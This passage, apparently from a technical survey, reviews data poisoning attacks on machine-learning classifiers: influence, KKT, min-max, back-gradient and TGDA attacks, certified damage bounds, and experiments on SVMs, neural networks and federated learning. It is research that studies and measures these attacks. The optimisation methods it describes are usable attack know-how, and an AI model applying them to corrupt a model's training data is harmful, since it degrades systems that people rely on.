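Here $\mu$ is the average training input, $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$, $f$ is the linear score and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix on the left is the Hessian, and the right-hand side is the negative of the mixed derivative. $V$ is the identity for ridge, a fraction of it for the elastic net, and zero for LASSO. For LASSO, whether the matrix is invertible therefore depends only on the data. The system also allows every weight to change when a point moves slightly, although a LASSO weight at exactly zero normally stays there. An exact version would cover only the features with nonzero weights.

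The experiment tested detectors of malicious PDF files. Each file's features were the counts of 114 keywords, capped at 20 to limit the file's influence. With 75 poison files added to 300 clean ones, LASSO's test error rose from 2% to about 20%, and the errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Flipping the labels of random files did far less damage. Because ε was 25%, the roughly 18 points of added error do not meet the test that added error must exceed ε. The attack had a stronger effect on feature selection. With less than 5% poison, the features LASSO selected overlapped with its original selection hardly more than a random selection would.

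Xiao and colleagues also repeated the attack with a separate sample of 300 files in place of the victim's training set, and it worked about as well.

When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the attacker can also adjust the poison's label continuously. In the one-weight example, $\partial w/\partial y_c = x_c/(100 + x_c^2)$, so points far from zero again have more leverage. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning for linear regression, using data from health care, loan assessment and real estate. They built an optimisation attack and a fast statistical one that requires little knowledge of the training process. They also proposed a defence with a proven upper limit on the harm poisoning can do against it. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression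 Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, later added a black-box attack, tried it on a medical problem, and tested another defence on 26 datasets. They conclude that this defence effectively mitigates their own attack and the earlier ones. Regression models aren't scored by accuracy, so these results can't be compared directly with those for classifiers.

### Maximising the training loss

Gradient attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage. Steinhardt and colleagues looked for an upper bound that holds for any attack. Their defender discards every training example outside a feasible set $\mathcal F$, then trains on the rest. They replaced the loss on clean test data, which the attacker wants to increase, with the loss on the poisoned training set. Since no example has a negative loss, adding the poison's loss to the clean loss cannot lower the total.

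The attacker and the victim then compete over the same quantity, which the attacker raises by choosing poison and the victim lowers by choosing weights. With $n$ clean examples,

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal F}\, \min_\theta\, \frac1n \mathcal L(D_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup D_p, \theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \left[ \frac1n \mathcal L(D_{\mathrm{tr}}, \theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \right] .$$

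The right-hand side is easier to calculate because, for fixed weights, the worst poison consists of copies of one point, the feasible example with the highest loss. In each of εn steps, the algorithm finds that example for the current weights, records it as a poison point, and takes a gradient step on the bracketed expression. The recorded points form the attack, and the lowest value of the bracketed expression across these steps is the upper bound. For a convex loss and a fixed filter, the gap between the bound and the training loss that the attack achieves shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

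The bound limits the test loss only if the clean training loss is close to the test loss and the filter removes few useful clean examples. It can also be much too high. In the earlier example with a hundred points at $x = \pm 1$, suppose the poison is restricted to $-1 \le x \le 1$ and the model is trained with the hinge loss and no penalty. At ε = 3%, the bound is 0.06, and three poison points at $(1, -1)$ reach it. But the best weight is still 1, so the clean points still have zero loss, and all of the 0.06 comes from the poison points, which the model does not fit.

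Steinhardt and colleagues assumed a filter that removes examples too far from the true centre of their class. They certified that 30% poison could not raise a linear SVM's error above 7% in telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, or above 10% in telling images of dogs from images of fish. Their attacks reached an error of at most 4%. Against the same kind of filter, 3% poison raised the error on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, from 12% to 23%. Vulnerability therefore varies greatly between datasets, even for the same model. When the filter instead estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison could shift those estimates and raise the error on the digits to 40%.

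### Choosing the bad weights first

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed three attacks designed to get past filters. One of these, the influence attack, follows the response derivative, as the SVM attack does, and moves each poison point back into the feasible set after every step. They smoothed the hinge loss slightly, because otherwise its zero second derivative gives poor directions and the attack gets stuck. Their printed formula omits a factor of one over the number of training examples, because it combines an averaged Hessian with the loss of a single point. This changes only the step size, which they tuned by trial.

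Their KKT attack avoids the derivative by reversing the order of the problem. The attacker first picks target parameters $\theta_t$, a bad set of weights, which Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters. The attacker then looks for poison whose gradient at those weights cancels the gradient of the clean data:

$$\sum_{D_{\mathrm{tr}}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; x, y) + \sum_{D_p} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; x, y) = 0,$$

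with the gradient of the penalty included in the first sum. In the one-weight example, the clean points have a total gradient of −100 at $w = 0$, and the point $(10, -10)$ has a gradient of +100. Because the total loss is convex, a zero gradient means that the target is a global minimum, so training will end there. And because the attacker has fixed the weights in advance, there is no need to retrain or to invert a Hessian. For a linear SVM, finding the poison becomes a convex problem once the attacker has decided how to divide it between the classes. Gradient Canceling, a later attack on neural networks, uses the same equation.

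Choosing the target weights is difficult. A little poison can't make training produce weights that fit the clean data very badly, because other weights will fit the combined data better. Koh and colleagues generated candidate targets by adding test examples with flipped labels to the clean training set and training on the result. For the Enron spam dataset, they made 99 candidates by varying which examples they flipped and how many copies they added. They discarded any candidate that was both less harmful and harder to reach than another, then tried the attack with the remaining 48. Aiming at a target slightly out of reach sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a less harmful one.

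The third attack fixes the min-max method, which originally picked the examples with the highest loss under the current model. The model may never fit those examples, as in the hinge-loss case above, and a filter that removes badly fitted examples will catch them. Koh and colleagues therefore require each poison point to have a low loss under the target parameters, so that training on the poison moves the model towards weights that fit the poison.

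### Why two distinct points can be enough

All three attacks put most of their poison in very few places. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, any weights an attacker can produce with many different poison points can also be produced with two distinct points, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary. The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies and assumes that each class's feasible inputs form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of feasible inputs is also feasible.

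An SVM's trained weights depend on the poison only through the sum of its gradients, and a positive poison point $x$ inside the margin or on the wrong side has the gradient $-x$. Suppose an attacker replaces twenty such points with twenty copies of their average. The average is still feasible, and it still violates the margin because its score is the average of the twenty scores, so the sum of the gradients is unchanged. The total gradient at the old weights therefore remains zero. Since the loss is convex and the penalty makes its minimum unique, training ends at the same weights. By a similar argument, an attack on an SVM with ten classes needs at most 90 distinct points.

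Repetition makes the search much easier, though the amount of poison stays the same. On Enron, where ε = 3% means about 124 emails, the influence attack needs to optimise only two of them. Repetition also helps against filters that look for isolated examples, since each copy has dozens of identical neighbours. Adding a little random noise to each copy defeats a defence that deletes exact duplicates.

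### What 3% poison did to two text classifiers

Koh and colleagues tested the attacks on linear SVMs trained on 4,137 Enron emails and 25,000 IMDB reviews, with word counts as features. The victim used one of five filters, each removing the most unusual 5% of each class. The errors below are the lowest over the five filters, which is what the attacker could achieve without knowing which filter the victim would use.

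| Attack at ε = 3% | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Improved min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The strongest attack lowered the Enron model's accuracy by 20.8 points, or about seven points for each percent of poison. The averaged runs of the 2012 SVM attack work out to about 1.6 points per percent. These training sets are also far larger than the hundred images used in 2012, so a tiny sample cannot explain the damage.

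The error depended heavily on the quality of the attack. An influence attack without the improvements, similar to the gradient attacks in earlier papers, never raised the Enron error above 10%. The original min-max method, even with better handling of word counts, reached only 10.0% against the filter that removes badly fitted examples. Someone who had tried only these attacks would have concluded that the filters worked fairly well.

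Koh and colleagues also ran the improved min-max attack on a linear SVM trained on all ten MNIST digits. With 3% poison, the error rose by 6.2 points, from 7.5% to 13.7%. With the same dataset and poison fraction, the attack of Lu and colleagues raised the error of logistic regression by only 2.79 points. Logistic regression may therefore seem robust partly because of the attack used on it, although the two teams gave their attackers different information and different freedom over labels.

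Stronger regularisation did not generally protect the Enron model. When the filter removed examples far from the class centres, raising the victim's penalty on large weights while keeping the poison fixed tended to increase the test error. A stronger penalty limits the influence of each clean point as well as each poison point. Koh and colleagues suggest that a more constrained model is less able to fit both the clean data and the poison, and conclude that their attacks do not depend on overfitting.

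### How much poison a target requires

The KKT attack needs a poison budget in advance and does not guarantee that the trained model will reach the target model. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) presents an attack that has such a guarantee and adds points one at a time. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the clean data plus the poison so far, then adds the feasible point on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most. If the loss is convex and training uses suitable regularisation, the trained model converges to the target as the number of poison points grows. In experiments, the attack came closer to every target than an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues with the same number of points. For indiscriminate poisoning, though, it was only about as successful as the earlier attack, since a model closer to the target does not necessarily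 make more errors.

The guarantee puts no limit on how much poison convergence takes. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* also proves a lower bound on the number of points, and the idea behind it is short. Training will settle on the target $\theta_t$ only if no rival $\theta$ has a lower total loss. If the rival fits the clean data better, the poison has to make up the difference. Leaving out the penalty on the weights, the number of poison points must satisfy

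$$N_p \;\ge\; \frac{\mathcal L(D_{\mathrm{tr}}, \theta_t) - \mathcal L(D_{\mathrm{tr}}, \theta)}{\max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal F}\, [\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta_t; x, y)]}$$

for every rival that fits the clean data better. In the least-squares example with coordinates between −1 and 1, take a flat line as the target. Comparing it with the clean slope of 1 shows that the attacker needs at least 34 poison points. Rivals with slopes closer to zero raise the requirement towards 100, which is exactly the number of copies of $(1, -1)$ that flattens the line.

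### Where the damage comes from, and what the attacker needs

Koh and colleagues observe that an attacker could do much less damage to a learner that directly minimised its number of training mistakes. Adding $N_p$ poison points to $N_c$ clean ones can give the best clean model at most $N_p$ extra mistakes. The learner would choose a model with no more total mistakes than this one, so its error on the clean training data could rise by at most $N_p/N_c$, which is ε. An attack could therefore never add more error than poison, at least on the training set. The hinge loss is unbounded, which made it possible for the Enron model to lose about seven times ε in test accuracy. However, minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard, so victims can't simply switch to it.

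The Enron and IMDB results assume that the attacker knows the clean training set, the victim's training procedure and the test set, and uses the test set to choose the target parameters. Some of the damage on Enron may therefore be specific to its 1,035 test emails. This is less of a concern for IMDB, which has 25,000 test reviews. Knowing the exact training method mattered less. When the victim used logistic loss, or made a single pass through the data instead of training to the end, the attacks still worked against every filter except the one that removes badly fitted examples.

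How much the attacker gains from seeing the training data depends on the problem. The PDF attack worked nearly as well with substitute files, but *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that substitute data does not always work as well. It constructs a LASSO problem in which a few poison examples can make the model select one irrelevant feature, and which feature is vulnerable depends on the training sample. An attacker who sees the sample can find that feature, but without the sample the attack fails with high probability.

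The theorems about cancelling gradients, converging to a target and bounding the damage depend on training that reaches a global minimum. The response derivative also becomes unreliable for deep networks. Koh and colleagues warn that poison made for a network trained from one random start might fail on a network trained from another. But non-convex training could also help the attacker. Steinhardt and colleagues note that their upper bound would no longer hold, because poison might lead training into a bad local minimum, which convex models don't have.

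## What happened when the attacks were tried on neural networks

An attacker finds the response derivative of a convex model by solving a linear system built on the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every weight. This is quick for a linear classifier that separates two MNIST digits, which has only 785 weights, counting the constant. A convolutional network for the same images can have more than 450,000. Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries, and the time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. The formula also holds only where the slope of the training loss is zero, and people usually stop training a network before it reaches that point.

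Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) avoided both problems in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They describe their attack as the first to poison a deep network end to end, accounting for the weights of every layer. In an earlier demonstration, Koh and Liang had frozen all the layers except the last, which left a convex model to attack.

### Running the training backwards

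Gradient descent is a chain of small updates. With step size $\eta$, each one is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal L(w_t, x_c) .$$

Moving the poison point $x_c$ slightly changes every update, and each change carries over into the weights that follow. Back-gradient poisoning adds up these effects over $T$ updates. It starts at the end of training, with $a$ equal to the slope of the validation loss at the final weights and $d$ equal to zero. For each update, going backwards, it computes

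$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\, a\,\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal L, \qquad a \leftarrow a - \eta\, a\,\nabla_w^2 \mathcal L .$$

The left-hand rule adds the poison point's effect through that one update. The right-hand rule carries $a$ back past the update, so that $a$ measures how strongly the validation loss depends on the weights before that update. When the loop reaches the start of training, $d$ is the gradient the attacker needs. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of second derivatives takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and the attacker never has to write out the Hessian.

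The loop needs the weights at every update. Storing them all would take too much memory for a large network and a long training run, so the attack recomputes them by undoing the updates one at a time:

$$w_{t-1} \approx w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal L(w_t, x_c) .$$

Muñoz-González and colleagues' rule for reversing an update is approximate, though they treat it as exact. It uses the gradient at the later weights, while the original update used the gradient at the earlier ones. If the loss is a parabola with curvature $h$, an update with step size $\eta$ followed by its reversal multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta^2 h^2$. This factor would be 1 if the reversal were exact, and it is close to 1 only for small steps.

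The attacker can also cut the simulated training short. In the least-squares example with one weight, the exact response derivative at the poison point $(10, -10)$ was −0.05. If training starts from a weight of zero with a step size of 0.001, five updates give −0.034 and twenty give −0.049. Most of the experiments used 60 to 200 updates.

### Spam, malware and digits

The attack worked on a small network. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained three spam filters on 100 emails each: logistic regression, Adaline (a linear model trained with squared error), and a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. They started from label flips and optimised up to 20 poison points, one at a time, averaging the results over ten random splits of the data. When poison made up 15% of the training data, error reached as much as 30% for the linear models and 25% for the network. On a second dataset, of ransomware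 and harmless programs, the network seemed about as vulnerable as the linear models. Nonlinearity alone therefore does not protect a model, at least with a hundred training examples and this much poison.

They also tested whether poison made for one model would harm another. Poison made for one linear model did about as much damage to the other linear model as to its target. It did less damage to the network, but the effect was still noticeable. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear models.

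The attack on handwritten digit recognition targeted a logistic regression model trained on 1,000 images of all ten MNIST digits. Poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the model's error, a far larger effect than random label flips had. Another version of the attack was designed to make the model read 8s as 3s. With less than 4% of the data poisoned, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%, with little harm to the other digits.

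One experiment tested the attack on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Adding ten poison images, or 1%, raised the network's error slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and poison made for the network affected logistic regression no more than random label flips did.

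The experiment used only ten poison images and five data splits, which is weak evidence for a conclusion about deep networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues call it a proof of concept and ask for a more systematic study. The poison images made for the convolutional network looked the same as the images they started from, while those made for logistic regression had visibly changed. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that the shape of the network's decision function may explain this, since tiny changes to a test image can also alter a network's answer. However, the poison images would also look unchanged if the optimisation had made little progress.

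Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues later described these attacks as ineffective against neural networks, lowering accuracy by less than 1% (*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, 2020). This description fits the convolutional network but not the ten-neuron spam filter.

### Poisoning as a game with a leader and a follower

In 2022, Lu and colleagues ran the more systematic comparison and introduced a new attack called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA). They describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim replies by training on it. This is the same bilevel problem, described in a way that emphasizes the order of moves. When Lu and colleagues reversed that order in their algorithm, the attack lowered a convolutional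 network's accuracy by 0.47 points instead of 1.11.

The "total gradient" in the name is the slope of the attacker's objective, including the effect of the poison on the trained weights:

$$\frac{d L}{d D_p} = -\,\nabla_{D_p}\nabla_w \mathcal L \; H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L .$$

This is the chain rule from the earlier attacks with the response derivative filled in. TGDA finds the vector $v = H^{-1}\nabla_w L$ without inverting $H$ by solving $Hv = \nabla_w L$ with conjugate gradients, a method that improves a guess step by step and needs only products of $H$ with a vector. Since $v$ does not depend on which poison image the attacker wants to change, the same $v$ can be used for all of them. As the number of unrolled updates grows, the derivative computed by back-gradient poisoning approaches this one.

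Each attacker step uses the simulated victim's current weights. Earlier attacks on networks let the simulated victim take one training step between attacker steps. Lu and colleagues let it take 20, because people normally train a model to convergence before deploying it.

They also trained a second network, the generator, instead of optimising each poison image individually. The generator takes a clean image and its label and produces a poison image with the same label. The attack adjusts the generator's weights, which changes all the poison images together. With 42,000 MNIST images for training and 18,000 for validation, a poison fraction of 3% means 1,260 poison images. A larger fraction would not take longer to compute. Generators had been used for poisoning before. Zhao and colleagues list an attack by Yang and colleagues that also uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its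 input. TGDA's generator is first trained as an autoencoder, so its first poison images look like clean ones. Without this pretraining, the damage fell from 1.11 points to 0.41 for the convolutional network and from 2.79 to 0.26 for logistic regression.

For the final test, Lu and colleagues discarded the simulated victim and trained a new model from scratch, so the accuracy drop measures the poison's effect on a training run it was not tuned on.

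### The comparison on MNIST

The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points at ε = 3%, with the hours needed to compute the poison in parentheses. Min-max is Steinhardt and colleagues' attack, and improved min-max is Koh and colleagues' version of it. Lu and colleagues adapted both to neural networks.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
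| *Clean accuracy* | *92.35%* | *98.04%* | *99.13%* |
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.06 (246) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.09 (2,153) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network took about 90 days to run and lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. TGDA lowered accuracy by twelve times as much in about three days. Min-max poison, which does not necessarily raise the loss on clean data, even improved the network's accuracy.

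Logistic regression also lost little. With 3% poison, none of the five attacks lowered its accuracy by as much as 3 points, and TGDA only tied with improved min-max. Hong and colleagues saw something similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used Steinhardt and colleagues' method to attack a logistic regression that tells dresses from coats. With 40% poison, the model lost about 18% of its clean accuracy. Convexity makes the best poison easier to compute, but that poison may still do little harm.

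How much more robust the convolutional network looks than logistic regression depends on the attack and on how the damage is measured. Logistic regression lost 28 times as many percentage points of accuracy as the network under back-gradient poisoning, but only 2.5 times as many under TGDA. Its own loss was about the same under both attacks, so almost all of the narrowing came from TGDA being more effective against the network. Relative to its original error, the network was hurt more by TGDA than logistic regression was. Its error more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%, while that of logistic regression rose by only about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%.

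TGDA lowered accuracy further when given more computation. When Lu and colleagues took 20 attacker steps for every training step, instead of the reverse, the drops grew to 3.06 points for logistic regression and 1.71 for the three-layer network, at ten times the computation. Their transfer tests show that TGDA had not found the best poison even for logistic regression, the convex model. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 from poison made for logistic regression itself. Gradient Canceling later caused larger drops. In the other direction, poison made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points.

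The comparison also somewhat overstates TGDA's advantage. Lu and colleagues ran the attacks that make poison one point at a time with each attack's original code, outside the common set-up. They reported the spread over repeated runs only for TGDA, so differences of a few hundredths of a point between the other attacks may be noise. The main table omits the strongest competitor, pGAN, a 2019 attack that also trains a network to generate poison. In a separate test of defences, pGAN lowered the three models' accuracy by 2.52, 1.09 and 0.74 points when no defence was used. TGDA lowered accuracy more than pGAN did, but by a much smaller margin than it had over back-gradient poisoning.

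In the same experiments, Lu and colleagues also added as many label-flipped images as there were clean ones (ε = 100%), and report that the two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy. Losses that small are plausible only if the wrong labels varied from image to image, but for the main comparison they used a fixed rule that turns label $y$ into $10 - y$. If every 3 had a copy labelled 7 and every 7 a copy labelled 3, a network could not tell from the training data which label was right, and accuracy on those digits should fall to about half.

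### Larger drops on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes such as planes, dogs and ships. Lu and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on this dataset. They thought back-gradient poisoning needed too much computation, so they adapted MetaPoison, which Huang, Geiping and colleagues published in 2020 for targeted attacks. MetaPoison calculates the poison's effect over only two training steps, but averages over 24 partly trained copies of the victim network so that the poison does not depend on the state of any one copy.

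| Attack at ε = 3% | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| *Clean accuracy* | *69.44%* | *94.95%* |
| Label flips | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Adapted MetaPoison | 1.13 (35 hours) | 2.05 (108 hours) |
| TGDA | 4.29 (42 hours) | 5.54 (162 hours) |

Lu and colleagues ran TGDA on eight graphics processors. For ResNet-18, they had to split the dataset into eight parts and attack each one separately, and they write that attacking larger datasets such as ImageNet still takes too much computation.

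Both networks lost more accuracy than the 3% share of poison, so TGDA counts as effective on CIFAR-10. The deeper network lost more than the shallower one, the reverse of the pattern on MNIST. Lu and colleagues conclude that MNIST is harder to poison. They did not attack a linear model on CIFAR-10, so these figures don't show whether one would have lost more than ResNet-18.

Only the MNIST table compares convex and deep models on the same data. Comparisons across datasets can support opposite conclusions. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost twice as many points as logistic regression on MNIST, which would suggest that deep networks are more fragile. The linear SVM on Enron emails lost 20.8 points to the same 3% of poison, about 19 times as many as the convolutional network on MNIST, which would suggest that deep networks are very robust. The first pair of results differs in the dataset as well as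 the model, and the second also differs in the attack and in what the attacker knew.

Changing existing images could lower accuracy much more than adding new ones. Lu and colleagues simplified TGDA so that it could alter a chosen share of the CIFAR-10 training images. ResNet-18 still reached 93.2% accuracy with 20% of the images altered. With 80% altered, the remaining clean images were enough to keep accuracy at 85.8%. When all the images were altered, accuracy fell to 16.7%.

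These measurements are from 2022 and show what the attacks of that time achieved. Newer related studies have often tested something different. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, for instance, tests label flips on logistic regression, a linear SVM and random forests (groups of decision trees that vote), but not on deep networks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but with targeted poison. They altered 1% of the training images imperceptibly and kept the labels correct, aiming to make the network mistake one particular photograph of a plane for a chosen other class. Across 900 combinations of photograph and class, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the combinations, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17%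 of them. So small amounts of poison do affect the network, at least when the attack has to change only one answer.

### Poisoning a model that many devices train together

Separate evidence comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some devices. Each device trains it on its own data and sends back the change in the weights, and the server averages these changes into the shared model. An attacker who controls a device can poison the data on it. If attackers break into the training software, they can send back any change in the weights, an attack researchers call model poisoning.

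Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, asked how much harm either attacker could do to a real system. Earlier studies had often assumed that the attacker controls 20% or more of the devices. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of devices a realistic limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires much deeper access. They improved existing attacks of both kinds and tested the improved versions against a server that simply averages the changes it receives. Their data poisoning attack flips labels, and the attacker chooses how many to flip.

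| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning by 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These percentages of devices are not comparable with ε, because Shejwalkar and colleagues let a poisoned device hold up to 100 times as much data as an average one. At that limit, 0.1% of the devices could hold about 9% of all the data. How much that data affects the model depends on how the server combines the changes from each device. When the server used a simple rule that is more robust than averaging, such as limiting the size of each change, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings.

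This evaluation compares two kinds of attack on the same shared models, so it can't show whether linear models would have fared worse. It does show that these models could lose far more accuracy than they lost to poisoned data, because model poisoning did between 2.5 and 90 times as much damage with a tenth as many devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues say this is partly because poisoned data can only produce weight changes that some valid input would cause, while a model poisoner can submit any changes. But the model poisoner also sees the current model and adapts the attack during training, while the data poisoner has to choose the data before training begins.

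## The case that data and experimental settings explain much of the gap

With 3% poison and no filter, Suya and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a linear SVM on Enron emails by about 32 points, while logistic regression on the full MNIST dataset lost fewer than three points in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Both models are convex, so convexity cannot explain the difference between them. The contrast between fragile SVMs and robust networks may also come less from the models than from the data. On this view, the classical attacks became known for their results on tasks with very few training examples, only two classes, or classes that lie close together. Researchers then attacked networks on large image datasets, where linear models might have held up fairly well too.

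### One model, seven datasets

Suya and colleagues tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing the data. They attacked linear SVMs with the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks, the last of which adds points one at a time. The poison fraction was 3%, the victim used no filter, and the attacker knew both the training and the test data. The table shows the result of the strongest attack on each dataset. Adult is a set of census records used to predict income, and filtered Enron is the Enron dataset without the 3% of emails nearest the clean model's boundary.

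| Dataset | Clean error | Error with 3% poison | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 24.7% | 3.2 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 6.6 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 8.7% | 7.9 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 34.8% | 31.9 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.3% | 33.1 |

At the same poison fraction, the damage to an SVM varies between datasets by a factor of almost 14. The four attacks mostly gave similar results on any one dataset. Logistic regression showed the same pattern as the SVM, with error increases ranging from 1.8 points on MNIST 1–7 to 33.1 on Enron. Lu and colleagues' attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on all ten MNIST digits by 1.11 points, and an SVM that tells 1s from 7s loses only about twice that.

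Clean error does not reliably predict vulnerability to poisoning. The model for Adult has a high clean error, but the attack adds few mistakes. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error of the seven datasets and the largest increase in error under attack.

### How much a small training set matters

The 2012 SVM experiments also included the digit pair 1 and 7. With 100 training images, the average error reached 15–20% once poison made up 4–6% of the data. On the full set of about 13,000 images, Suya and colleagues needed 10% poison to raise the error by 7.7 points, although they had newer attacks and knew the test set. The two experiments also penalised large weights differently, so the number of images may not explain the whole difference.

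Lu and colleagues ran the 2012 SVM attack and the back-gradient attack on MNIST 1–7 with training sets of increasing size, keeping the poison fraction at 3%. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew. This may be partly because a boundary fitted to a small sample is easier to move. But a larger training set also means more poison points at the same poison fraction, and both attacks optimise their points one after another. The optimisation may therefore have become less effective while the best possible attack stayed almost as damaging.

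Theory suggests that the damage can persist in large datasets. Suya and colleagues prove that, for a suitably regularised convex model, the result of the best possible attack approaches a fixed value as the training set grows. That value depends on the data distribution and can be high. Enron and IMDB, for example, have thousands of training examples and are still easy to poison.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022 for targeted attacks, also links vulnerability to the difficulty of the task. Under the conjecture, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate roughly $N/n$ poison examples, where $n$ is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to get a given test input right. The tolerable fraction is then about $1/n$, whatever the size of the dataset. Suya and colleagues think this is too pessimistic for indiscriminate attacks, because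 the same poison has to harm many test inputs at once.

Dogfish, with 1,800 training images and 600 test images, shows how a small dataset can make an attack look stronger than it is. With a poison fraction of 0.1%, about two images, the test error rose from 0.8% to 9.5%, while the error on the clean training images was only 0.8%. At 3% poison, the test error was 31.8% and the training error 6.5%. The attacker had tuned the poison to those 600 test images, so most of the damage would probably not carry over to new ones. Suya and colleagues also took the training images into account, which is why the table gives a much lower error for Dogfish.

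### The best attack on two bell curves

To find out what makes a dataset vulnerable, Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack for a very simple case. Each input is a single number. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with centres $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The victim minimises the hinge loss of the score $wx + b$, but $w$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so training decides where the boundary lies and which side of it is positive. The attacker can place poisoned points anywhere between $-u$ and $u$.

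The best poison consists of copies of two points, $(-u, +1)$ and $(u, -1)$, which are the two ends of the permitted range with the wrong labels. With enough copies, training flips the sign of $w$, and the classifier's error rises from 2% without poison to 98%.

If there is too little poison to flip the sign, the attacker can only shift the boundary by some distance $s$. The error is then

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)+2s}{2\sigma}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)-2s}{2\sigma}\right),$$

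where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A shift does limited harm. Every poison point pulls on $b$ with the same strength as a clean point that violates the margin, so the boundary stops moving when the extra violations in one class match the number of poison points. Many points that violate the margin are still on the right side of the boundary. It follows from the formula that, if the class centres are at least two units apart, a shift adds less error than ε.

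Take centres at −5 and 5 with $\sigma = 1$. With 3% poison the boundary can move by about 2.4, almost halfway to one of the centres, but the error rises only from practically zero to 0.27%. Flipping the sign would ruin the classifier, but it takes extreme poison. A typical clean point has a hinge loss of 0 before the flip and 6 after it. A poison point at the end of the range has a loss of about $1+u$ before the flip and 0 after it. Flipping lowers the total loss only if

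$$\varepsilon\,(1+u) \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\gamma_2-\gamma_1}{2},$$

which in this example means that the poison must reach out to about 199, roughly forty times as far from the middle as the class centres. When both distances are large, the condition says roughly that the gap between the classes, divided by the width $2u$ of the permitted range, must be smaller than ε.

In a real SVM, $w$ can take any value, so the classifier does not have to flip all at once. Instead, extreme poison makes training shrink the weight. The scores of the clean points then lie closer together, so a small shift of the boundary misclassifies more of them. In simulations with unrestricted weights, the error grew gradually with $u$, and faster when the classes were more spread out.

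### Two ratios that track the damage

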